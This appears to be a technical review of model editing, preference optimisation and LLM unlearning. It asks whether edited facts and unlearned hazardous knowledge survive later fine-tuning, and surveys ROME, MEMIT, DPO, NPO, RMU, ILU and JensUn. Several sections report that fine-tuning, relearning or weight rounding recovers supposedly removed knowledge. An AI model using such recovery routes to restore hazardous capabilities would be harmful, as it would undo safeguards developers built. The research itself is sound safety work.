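# Preference optimisation after model editing or unlearning

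## What editing, unlearning and preference optimisation do to a model

Developers keep changing a language model after its main training ends. *Editing* alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output, to change a specific fact or behaviour and leave the rest as it was. *Unlearning* trains or edits the model to remove the influence of chosen data, or a whole body of knowledge. Most chat models also go through a *preference stage*, which is training on judgements about which answers are better. Each of these has its own literature, but far fewer experiments run them one after another, and most of those use ordinary supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) as the later stage, not preferences or rewards.

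Suppose a chat model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", and its developer edits the weights so that the completion becomes "Paris". A false fact makes a good test because later training data is unlikely to teach it by accident. The developer then has the model unlearn a topic, the laboratory handling of dangerous viruses. Finally, the developer trains the model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common preference method, on pairs of answers in which one is more helpful than the other. No pair mentions the Space Needle or viruses. Does the model still answer "Paris" and fail questions on virology after DPO? And do the earlier changes interfere with DPO, leaving the model less helpful than DPO would otherwise have made it? Below, the *pre-edit model* is the model before the edit or unlearning, and the *edited model* is the model after it but before the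 preference stage.

### An MLP layer as a memory

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token, the hidden state, through a stack of layers. Every layer adds two things to the hidden state: the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-step network that works on one token at a time. If $h^{l-1}$ is the hidden state entering layer $l$ and $a^l$ is the attention output, the MLP output $m^l$ is

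$$m^l = W_{\text{out}}^l\, k^l, \qquad k^l = f\big(W_{\text{in}}^l\, \gamma(h^{l-1}+a^l)\big),$$

where $W_{\text{in}}^l$ and $W_{\text{out}}^l$ are weight matrices, $f$ is a nonlinear function and $\gamma$ rescales its input. Most work on editing treats the second matrix as a lookup table. The vector $k^l$ is the *key*, which addresses the layer, and $m^l$ is the *value*, which the layer writes in response. At the last token of "The Space Needle" the key encodes the subject, and the value carries properties of that subject, its city among them.

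The evidence for this reading comes largely from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), which is also the source of the Space Needle example. They ran the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, then ran it again with noise on the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time to its value from the first run. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, the best layer recovered 6.6 points for MLP outputs and only 1.6 for attention outputs. These results suggest that recall of a fact passes through middle-layer MLPs at the end of the subject's name, but they don't show that those MLPs' weights alone hold the fact.

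### Writing a fact into chosen layers

A *located edit* changes only the layers that researchers think hold the fact. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues built on their tracing results, edits a single layer and computes the change in closed form.

It starts by finding the key. The method runs the model on the subject's name behind about 50 short random texts and averages the keys at the name's last token, which gives a vector $k_*$. Next it looks for a value. With the weights frozen, gradient descent adjusts the MLP's output vector at that token until the model predicts "Paris", while a penalty holds the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the subject remains a tower. The result is $v_*$. It remains to make the layer return $v_*$ for $k_*$ while disturbing its other associations as little as possible. Writing $W$ for the layer's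 original $W_{\text{out}}$, $K$ and $V$ for matrices whose columns are the keys and values already in the layer, and $\hat W$ for the edited matrix, ROME minimises $\lVert \hat W K - V\rVert$ subject to $\hat W k_* = v_*$. The solution is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

where $C = KK^{\top}$, which the method estimates from Wikipedia text, records how much the stored keys use each direction. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, hence a matrix of rank one.

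A little algebra shows what such an edit leaves behind. For any key $k$, the edited layer adds to its old output the vector

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

When $k = k_*$, the fraction is 1 and the matrix outputs the full value for "Paris". The fraction is 0, and the edit has no effect, when $k$ has nothing in common with $k_*$ after $C^{-1}$ discounts the directions that many keys share. A ROME edit is therefore a conditional addition to one matrix, and it depends on the earlier layers continuing to produce roughly $k_*$ for the subject. Later training in those layers can cause *key drift*, a change in the key for an edited fact.

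ROME writes one fact at a time and copes badly with many. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, solves for a whole batch at once. Let $K_1$ hold the keys of the new facts, $V_1$ the values they should return, and $R = V_1 - WK_1$ the gap between those values and what the layer returns now. The update is

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\big(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\big)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[kk^{\top}\big],$$

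where the expectation runs over keys from a sample of ordinary text and $\lambda$ (typically 15,000) sets how heavily old associations count against new ones. There is no exact constraint any more: the new facts and the old ones compete in a single least-squares problem.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over a range of layers, which in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) is layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it computes the hidden state that layer 8 should produce and the difference from the current one. It then changes layer 3 to make up a sixth of that difference. Because changing one layer alters the inputs of all the later ones, MEMIT re-runs the model before changing layer 4 to make up a fifth of what remains, and continues in this way until layer 8 makes up the rest. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, the model gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases, compared with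 21.0% when ROME was applied one fact at a time. MEMIT's edits leave low-rank additions in neighbouring layers, each supplying part of the new answer, with the later ones computed for keys that already reflect the changes in earlier layers.

The least-squares compromise has a cost, in that every update also moves the old associations a little, and over many rounds the damage accumulates. AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, introduced, tries to remove the compromise. It collects the keys $K_0$ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$, and keeps those with eigenvalues close to zero, the directions that the sampled keys hardly use. If these eigenvectors form the columns of $\hat U$, then $P = \hat U\hat U^{\top}$ projects any update into those directions, and since $PK_0 \approx 0$,

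$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0 .$$

The layer returns for every sampled key what it returned before, however large $\Delta$ is. The full update, with $K_p$ for the keys of facts edited in earlier rounds and $I$ for the identity matrix, is

$$\Delta P = RK_1^{\top}P\big(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I\big)^{-1}.$$

The equality would be exact if the eigenvalues were zero, but such eigenvalues are rare in practice, so Fang and colleagues treat those below 0.01 as zero. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3 with 8 billion parameters, using CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. Yet with AlphaEdit, specificity, the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects on which the model still behaves as it should, fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9%. The theorem covers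 the keys in the sample, but a neighbouring subject may well have a key close to an edited one.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same figures with the released code. They also found that performance held up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000, and that the advantage did not carry over evenly to newer models such as Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Phi-3. The decline may be partly because $P$ never changes. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, point out that the keys of newly edited facts increasingly occupy the directions that $P$ leaves free. Their method subtracts those directions from the projector after each round. For the running case, the more important limit is that the projection constrains only the edit, not later training, so a DPO step can move the weights in any direction, including those that hold "Paris".

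Some editing methods learn to produce the weight update instead of solving for it. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEND, which trains small auxiliary networks to turn the fine-tuning gradient for one example into a weight change, using a low-rank decomposition of the gradient to keep this tractable. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning* (2023) introduces MALMEN, which uses the same kind of network to edit many facts together and merges their separate weight changes into one by regularised least squares.

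### Training on preferences and rewards

Two of the usual unlearning methods take their loss from preference optimisation, so the preference objectives come first here.

Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. Supervised fine-tuning raises $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ on a set of example answers and involves nothing else. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the model generate its own answers and scores them. Its objective, here in the notation of Rozner, Battash and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization*, with $x$ for the prompt, is

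$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

$D$ is a set of prompts, and $r_\phi$ is a reward model, a second network with parameters $\phi$ that developers train on human comparisons to score answers. The *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is fixed, and the objective penalises the trained model for departing from it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probability distributions differ, and $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty.

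DPO reaches the same goal without a reward model. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Turning this around, the reward of an answer equals $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Now take the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, with $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the two rewards and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The prompt term cancels in the difference, and fitting the model to a dataset $D_p$ of prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer gives

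$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_p}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the probabilities of both answers fall. The loss also covers only the prompts in the preference data. In the running case, it has no term for the Space Needle, so training can affect "Paris" only through weights that the helpfulness pairs also use. The reference is normally a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start of preference optimisation, which here is the edited model, though a developer could use the pre-edit model instead.

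Other preference stages keep the sampling and the rewards. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF, trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect and reinforces answers that beat the prediction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) dispenses with that network. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ answers, obtains their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and gives answer $i$ the advantage

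$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where mean and std are the average and standard deviation over the group. Training then raises the probability of every token in answers with positive advantage and lowers it in answers with negative advantage, with a limit on the size of each step and usually a KL penalty towards a reference model. Four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 get advantages of 1, −1, −1 and 1. If all four had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the reward would supply no gradient from that prompt. GRPO thus learns from answers the model itself produces, and only where they differ in quality, whereas DPO in its usual form learns from a fixed list of answers that some other model may have written.

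### Removing knowledge

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines unlearning as eliminating the influence of specific targets, and the associated capabilities, while preserving performance on everything else. It separates two aims that people tend to conflate. The first is to remove the influence of certain documents, for example because of a copyright claim. The second is to remove a capability, such as one that could help someone make bioweapons, whichever documents taught it. The virology topic in the running case is an example of the second. For either aim, the developer needs a *forget set* $D_f$, examples whose influence should be removed, and usually a *retain set* $D_r$, examples on which behaviour should stay the same. When the aim is to remove the influence of data, the standard of success is a model trained from scratch without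 the forget set, which is too expensive to build for a large model.

Gradient ascent is the oldest approach and the crudest. It runs training backwards, by minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

which drives down the probability of every answer in the forget set. A log-probability has no lower limit, and neither has this loss. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show in a simple classifier that the gradient keeps its size even for answers the model has already stopped giving, so the weights go on moving. In their language-model experiments, general performance quickly dropped to zero and the output turned to gibberish. Developers therefore add a loss on the retain set, either the ordinary training loss or a KL penalty towards the original model.

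Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, treats each forget-set answer as the rejected half of a DPO pair and leaves out the preferred half. With $\rho = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, where the reference is the model before unlearning, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log\big(1+\rho^{\beta}\big)\big].$$

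The NPO gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight $2\rho^{\beta}/(1+\rho^{\beta})$. At the start, $\rho = 1$ and the weight is 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 0.54 when the log-probability of an answer has dropped by 10, and to about 0.01 when it has dropped by 50. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. On TOFU, a benchmark made of biographies of 200 fictitious authors, NPO combined with a retain loss gave usable results when half the data had to be unlearned, while earlier methods already struggled with a tenth.

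Refusal training uses DPO unchanged. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes using the original answer as $y_l$ and a sentence such as "I do not know the answer" as $y_w$.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) acts inside the network. It goes back to Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who published 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, together with an unlearning method that pushes activations off course on hazardous text. The survey gives the RMU losses as

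$$\mathcal L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert H_\theta(t) - c\,u\big\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert H_\theta(t) - H_{\text{orig}}(t)\big\rVert^2 .$$

$H_\theta(t)$ is the model's activation for token $t$ at one chosen layer, $H_{\text{orig}}(t)$ is the same activation in the original model, $L_x$ is the number of tokens in text $x$, $u$ is a fixed random unit vector, and $c$ sets its scale. The layer learns to output nearly constant noise on virology text and to reproduce its original activations on other text. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that the perturbation stays within a small window of MLP layers.

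It is harder to say what each unlearning method leaves in the weights than it is for a located edit, where the change is a known matrix. We can still infer something from the losses. Gradient ascent and NPO lower output probabilities on the forget set without specifying which weights should change. There is less reason to expect wide damage from NPO, because its gradient shrinks as those probabilities fall. Refusal training rewards the model for preferring one sentence over another, and the model can learn to decline while keeping the old knowledge. RMU disturbs the activations only in a narrow band of layers, so the weights in later layers may still hold what they held before but receive noise as input.

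Direct evidence on whether unlearning removes knowledge is mixed. Li and colleagues report that linear probes, simple classifiers used to detect knowledge in a model's activations, could not recover the removed material from their unlearned model. But a method that scrambles activations should defeat such a probe whatever the weights still contain. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which brief retraining or adversarial prompts recovered supposedly removed information.

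### One loss, several purposes

These categories overlap. NPO is an unlearning method that uses half of a preference loss. *CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) goes further by describing unlearning as a preference between two models and replacing the fixed reference with a term that follows the trained model's current confidence in the unwanted answer. Model editing is also used for deletion, and the overview by Liu and colleagues lists work that uses it to remove sensitive facts. Some editing methods use reinforcement learning. *EMSEdit* (2025) describes one, RLEdit, that uses it to train a MEND-type network for long sequences of edits.

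The clearest overlap between editing and preference optimisation is Rozner and colleagues' Knowledge Direct Preference Optimization (KDPO), which edits facts with a DPO loss. The new fact is the preferred answer, the model's current answer is the rejected one, and the reference is a copy of the model from before that edit. KDPO differs from standard DPO in how it produces the rejected answer. For example, a prompt might ask for Lionel Messi's birthplace, with "Milan, Italy" as the new answer. The model's own answer would be "Rosario, Argentina", and standard DPO would lower the probability of "Argentina" after "Rosario", damaging a true association that the edit was not meant to change. KDPO instead has the model predict each token of the rejected answer from the *new* answer's preceding tokens. After "Milan" the model already predicts "Italy", so the preferred and rejected tokens are the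 same and their terms cancel.

In tests with sequences of edits to LLaMA3-8B on zsRE questions, KDPO, which uses DPO to make the edits, reached 88.4% edit success, about the same as a fine-tuning baseline at 87.6%. It scored 40.4 on locality, which measures how well unrelated knowledge stays intact, while the baseline scored 4.5. The tests don't show whether an edit survives DPO run later for another purpose.

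The stages are therefore distinguished by their purpose and their place in the sequence, since all of them can use the same loss. A DPO run that writes "Paris" into the model is an edit, while one on virology questions with refusals as the preferred answers is unlearning. Running the same code on helpfulness pairs after both is the preference stage, and its data contain no instruction to keep or undo either change.

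The two questions can then take a measurable form. *Edit survival* is the share of edits that worked before the later training and still work after it. On CounterFact an edit usually counts as working when the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, that is, when the *edit margin*

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{new}}\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{old}}\mid x)$$

is above zero. A margin that shrinks from 8 to 0.5 leaves edit survival where it was, although the edit has become fragile, so the two measures belong together. Disturbance of the later training needs a comparison run, the same preference stage starting from the pre-edit model. And since a developer could also run DPO before touching the Space Needle at all, there is an *order effect* to measure: the difference in outcome between editing first and running the preference stage first.

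## What later fine-tuning does to unlearned knowledge

Unlike editing, unlearning often gives the model no new answer that researchers can check for. They instead test the model on the forgotten topic before and after the later training and look for a rise in accuracy. In all the language-model experiments below, the later training is supervised fine-tuning.

How to interpret a rise depends on the later fine-tuning data. These data may be unrelated to the forget set, like arithmetic problems, film reviews or the helpfulness pairs in the running case. They may be related to it, as a general microbiology course would be to the virology topic, or they may come from the forget set itself. An ordinary preference stage resembles only training on unrelated data, since developers choose preference pairs for tone and usefulness, without the forgotten topic in mind. But preference datasets are large,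 and a few hundred stray biology questions could accidentally turn an unrelated run into a related one. Training on the forget set measures resistance to an adversary, since someone who wanted the knowledge back would try it, and it recovers a good deal of that knowledge after most unlearning methods.

### How the families of methods compare

In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) tested twelve unlearning methods against two extremes of later fine-tuning. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn the biosecurity material in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They then fine-tuned the result either on forget-set text (in-domain relearning) or on unrelated tasks (out-of-domain fine-tuning). The unrelated tasks were GSM8K (school maths problems), SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive) and MNLI (judging whether one sentence implies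 another).

They sort the methods into three families. Divergence-driven methods, such as NPO and gradient ascent variants, push the model's output probabilities away from those of the original model. Representation misalignment methods include RMU and similar methods. Rejection-based methods train the model to refuse, using DPO or another loss.

How well a method appears to work depends heavily on the form of the question. Before any later training, NPO and RMU score almost the same on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, at 28% and 27%, where guessing gives 25%. But Fan and colleagues show a question on which both unlearned models choose the same wrong option yet differ in free text. The NPO model repeats the string "@nate", while the RMU model writes a meaningless English phrase. NPO had pushed the scores of all four option letters close to zero, so none was a likely next token, while RMU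 had kept the scores at their usual size and reordered them. NPO also did wider damage, scoring 46% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 60% for RMU.

Fan and colleagues also report an entailment score, the share of free-text answers that a separate classifier labels as implying the correct one. The families of methods rank differently on multiple choice and free text. Rejection-based methods look weakest on multiple choice, probably because a model can learn to write "I don't know" and still pick the right letter. Their free-text results vary much more, and DPO does best among them. Divergence-driven methods generally cause the most forgetting in both formats and the largest loss of general ability.

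In-domain relearning and out-of-domain fine-tuning both brought unlearned knowledge back, and in-domain relearning brought back more. Among methods with no special defence, the divergence-driven ones resisted in-domain relearning best. Under out-of-domain fine-tuning the order can reverse: on multiple-choice questions, RMU kept more of its unlearning than NPO did. DPO was the most robust of the rejection-based methods to out-of-domain fine-tuning, but it had no consistent advantage under in-domain relearning. So a method chosen for its resistance to relearning attacks could well do worse than another under ordinary later training.

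The collapsed letter scores suggest that NPO is weak here partly because it made the answer letters unlikely tokens, although Fan and colleagues don't test this. Fine-tuning on any task with short, well-formed answers could make the letters likely again, and the score would then reflect whatever virology knowledge remained in the weights. RMU's model never lost the ability to name a letter, so it had less to regain in this way.

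### Penalising sensitivity to a later task

Several methods add a defence to the unlearning loss. One of them, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), targets unrelated fine-tuning in particular. It comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, three of whom also worked on the benchmark. ILU borrows from invariant risk minimisation, a technique for training a model on data from several environments so that the same final predictor is optimal in all of them. Wang and colleagues treat each possible later task as an environment. Requiring exact optimality would mean solving one optimisation problem inside another, so they use a standard shortcut and minimise

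$$\ell_u(\theta) \;+\; \lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\ell\big(w\cdot\theta;\,D\big)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}.$$

Here $\ell_u$ is the usual unlearning loss, from NPO or RMU with a retain term, and $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss on an auxiliary dataset $D$. The number $w$ multiplies the model's output scores and is fixed at 1; it is there only so that one can take the derivative with respect to it. At each step the method computes the unlearning loss, draws a batch from $D$, and adds the squared derivative of that batch's loss with respect to $w$. The model forgets less if $\lambda$ is too large, and the protection disappears if it is too small.

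If the model gives token $j$ the score $z_j$ and the probability $p_j$, and the correct token is $y$, the derivative for that token is $\sum_j p_j z_j - z_y$. The penalty is the square of this derivative's average over the batch. It is zero when no overall rescaling of the scores would lower the loss on $D$, but it does not constrain the other ways fine-tuning can change the model's billions of weights. Wang and colleagues motivate ILU as keeping the model stationary under fine-tuning, but a zero penalty is a much weaker condition, so the case for the method has to rest on its results.

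They use only GSM8K for $D$. Adding a news-classification set and a set of pronoun puzzles gave no further protection, perhaps because the unlearning update then has to agree with several tasks at once. Using the forget set as $D$ worked less well than using GSM8K, which fits the form of the loss, since the penalty can then favour getting the forgotten material right while $\ell_u$ works against it.

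In the main test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr-7B-beta on each of six later tasks until accuracy on the task levelled off. They report one minus the accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The table gives the accuracy itself, so lower numbers mean more forgetting. The "after" column averages accuracy over three points in the fine-tuning (a quarter of the way, halfway and the end), then over the six tasks.

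| Method | WMDP accuracy before fine-tuning | WMDP accuracy after | Accuracy on the later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64% | 63% | 82.5% |
| RMU | 32% | 58% | 82.4% |
| RMU with ILU | 32% | 35% | 82.3% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% | 80.3% |
| NPO with ILU | 44% | 44% | 81.2% |

Fine-tuning on data that contained no biosecurity material reversed most of RMU's effect, and ILU prevented nearly all of that loss without making the later tasks harder to learn. GSM8K was both the auxiliary task and one of the six tests, but this overlap doesn't seem to have inflated the results, since RMU with ILU ended at 36% after GSM8K and between 33% and 38% after the five tasks it had not seen. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO with ILU matched TAR, a defence that simulates later tampering during unlearning, at 30%. ILU took about two hours to train and TAR about five days. ILU also reduced the damage from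 relearning on forget-set examples, though less than sharpness-aware minimisation, which was designed for that attack and looks for weights around which the loss is flat.

The rows for RMU and NPO contradict the benchmark, where RMU was more robust than NPO to unrelated fine-tuning. Part of the difference may come from the starting points. On Zephyr, NPO had removed much less knowledge than RMU, so fine-tuning had less to restore. When Wang and colleagues applied NPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model used in the benchmark, accuracy rose from 27% to 39% after fine-tuning, a gain of 12 points compared with 5 on Zephyr. Training length also differs, since the benchmark stopped after 250 steps.

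*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues more generally that the size of a rebound is hard to interpret when two methods start from different levels of accuracy. It addresses this by saving the model after every epoch of unlearning, applying the same recovery test to each saved copy, and comparing copies that had forgotten equally much. Neither the benchmark nor the ILU comparison of RMU with NPO does this, so it remains unclear which of the two methods holds up better under unrelated fine-tuning.

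Wang and colleagues also tested ILU on MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting particular texts, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. They compared it only with NPO. One MUSE score measures whether the model reproduces passages word for word, and another measures whether it can answer questions about their content. On the news articles, the verbatim score was 58.4 before unlearning and 2.5 after NPO. Later fine-tuning raised it to between 3.6 (on film reviews) and 57.3 (on WinoGrande, the set of pronoun puzzles). The effect of unrelated data therefore depends heavily on the task, and a test with only one task could have shown almost no recovery or almost full recovery. With ILU, the verbatim score never rose above 2.1.

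The content scores are less impressive. For the Harry Potter books, both methods brought the score down from 59.4 to 0, but after the six tasks it rose to between 32 and 38 with NPO and between 14 and 31 with ILU. For the news articles, ILU's score stayed close to its starting value of 47, but the model had scored 64 before unlearning, so much of the content had never been removed. ILU's protection also came with lower accuracy in one case. After unlearning the news articles, the model reached 59.0% on the pronoun puzzles with ILU, compared with 67.4% with NPO.

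To explain this, Wang and colleagues compare directions in weight space. They subtract the weights before a training stage from the weights after it and take the cosine between two such differences, where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the exact opposite. Fine-tuning an NPO model partly reversed the weight change from unlearning (cosine −0.41), whereas for ILU the two changes were nearly at right angles (0.09). The explanation is plausible, but it is hard to understand why they find a cosine of −0.92 between NPO's change and the change that fine-tuning makes to the original model. That is remarkably close to opposite for two tasks that are supposed to have little in common.

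### JensUn and a fixed refusal

ILU adds a term to an existing loss. JensUn, from Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, changes the loss itself. It teaches the model to answer every forget-set question with "No idea" and to behave as before on the retain set, and it measures both with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$,

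$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,M).$$

Let $\tilde y$ be the phrase "No idea", repeated and cut to the length of the true answer, and let $\delta_{\tilde y_t}$ be the distribution that puts all its probability on the token $\tilde y_t$. The two losses are

$$\mathcal L_F = \frac{1}{N_F}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f}\sum_t \mathrm{JSD}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\tilde y_{<t})\,\Vert\,\delta_{\tilde y_t}\big),$$

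$$\mathcal L_R = \frac{1}{N_R}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\sum_t \mathrm{JSD}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $N_F$ and $N_R$ are the numbers of examples and the reference is the model before unlearning. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two.

One could teach the same refusal with a KL divergence, which here amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on "No idea", but the first steps would differ from those under JSD. Suppose the model gives the next refusal token probability $q$. Singh and colleagues prove that the gradient with respect to the output scores has total size $2(1-q)$ under KL and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ under JSD. At $q = 0.001$ these are about 2.0 and 0.007. The retain loss has no gradient at the start, because the model still equals its reference, so under KL nothing restrains the first large updates. Under JSD the forget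 gradient starts small, and the retain gradient can grow with it. The JSD is also bounded, unlike the loss in gradient ascent, so it is practical to unlearn for longer.

The test set, Less Prominent Facts, has 100 forget questions on five historical topics, such as the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, and 400 retain questions on neighbouring topics, used for training. Singh and colleagues ask each forget question in 15 paraphrases, with and without other questions before it, and count a fact as forgotten only if every answer is wrong. By that measure, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct knew 76% of the facts before unlearning. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on either 200 general-knowledge questions from other subjects or the retain questions. The results after 400 unlearning steps were as follows.

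| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated questions | After retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL divergence | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

JensUn's 3% is the best published figure in this comparison, and the model's general answers stayed about as good as the original's. But the result depends on the length of unlearning. With 200 steps instead of 400, JensUn also ended at 3% after fine-tuning on the unrelated questions but rose to 23% after fine-tuning on the retain questions. Singh and colleagues call JensUn the only method that resists relearning, but this understates RMU's resistance. RMU gained only three points after fine-tuning on unrelated data, though from a worse start. This agrees with the benchmark and suggests that RMU's collapse in the ILU experiments was specific to that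 set-up.

In harder tests, Singh and colleagues trained the model further on the forget questions from two topics. As this training went on, the model answered 3, then 8, then 9 of the 60 questions on the other three topics. Supplying up to half of the 20 Salem questions never brought back the answers to more than one of the rest. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits, which can undo other unlearning methods, recovered none of the forgotten answers.

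JensUn removed less knowledge on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. Before any later training, the Phi-3 Mini model still answered 16.3% of the fill-in-the-blank questions and 6.1% of the direct questions correctly under the same kind of strict scoring. When the number of people to forget doubled to 20, accuracy on the direct questions rose to 16.9%. The resistance to relearning that Singh and colleagues report on the historical facts may therefore not carry over to larger bodies of knowledge such as virology.

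A follow-up paper, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026), repeats the test with the retain set and introduces a successor, JensUn++. It reports that topics forgotten with JensUn++ do not resurface when the model later unlearns others. The two papers share three authors, so the follow-up is not an independent reproduction, and no outside group appears to have published one.

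JensUn trains a habit of saying "No idea", and preference data that rewards informative answers might reward the model for dropping that habit on the forgotten topics. General-knowledge questions don't directly do this, so the preference stage calls for particular caution. Refusals had already spread slightly to the retain questions, where 4.2% of answers were refusals or broken repetitions of one. The share was 9.0% for topics close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

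### Suppressed or removed

If accuracy returns after fine-tuning on unrelated data, the knowledge must have been in the weights all along. The pronoun puzzles contain no BBC articles, yet training on them restored the NPO model's verbatim score for those articles almost to its original level. Unlearning had made the text hard to retrieve but had not removed it. Singh and colleagues likewise write that earlier work on relearning from unrelated data implies "information suppression, not eradication".

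Rounding the weights gives even cleaner evidence, because it supplies no data. When Fan and colleagues stored an NPO model's weights in 4 bits, its content score for the Harry Potter books rose from 2.1 to 30.3. On WMDP, NPO stayed at 28% after the same rounding. This doesn't show that the knowledge was removed, because passing one such test rules out only one way of recovering it, and unrelated fine-tuning did bring WMDP knowledge back in NPO models.

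Recovery from related data is harder to interpret, because training on microbiology will improve a model's score on a virology test even if it never learned virology. The retain questions in the JensUn experiments concern neighbouring events, and some could help a model work out or guess a forgotten answer. Part of the rise from 0% to 23% after 200 unlearning steps might therefore be new learning, although this is less likely with questions about specific names and dates than with multiple choice.

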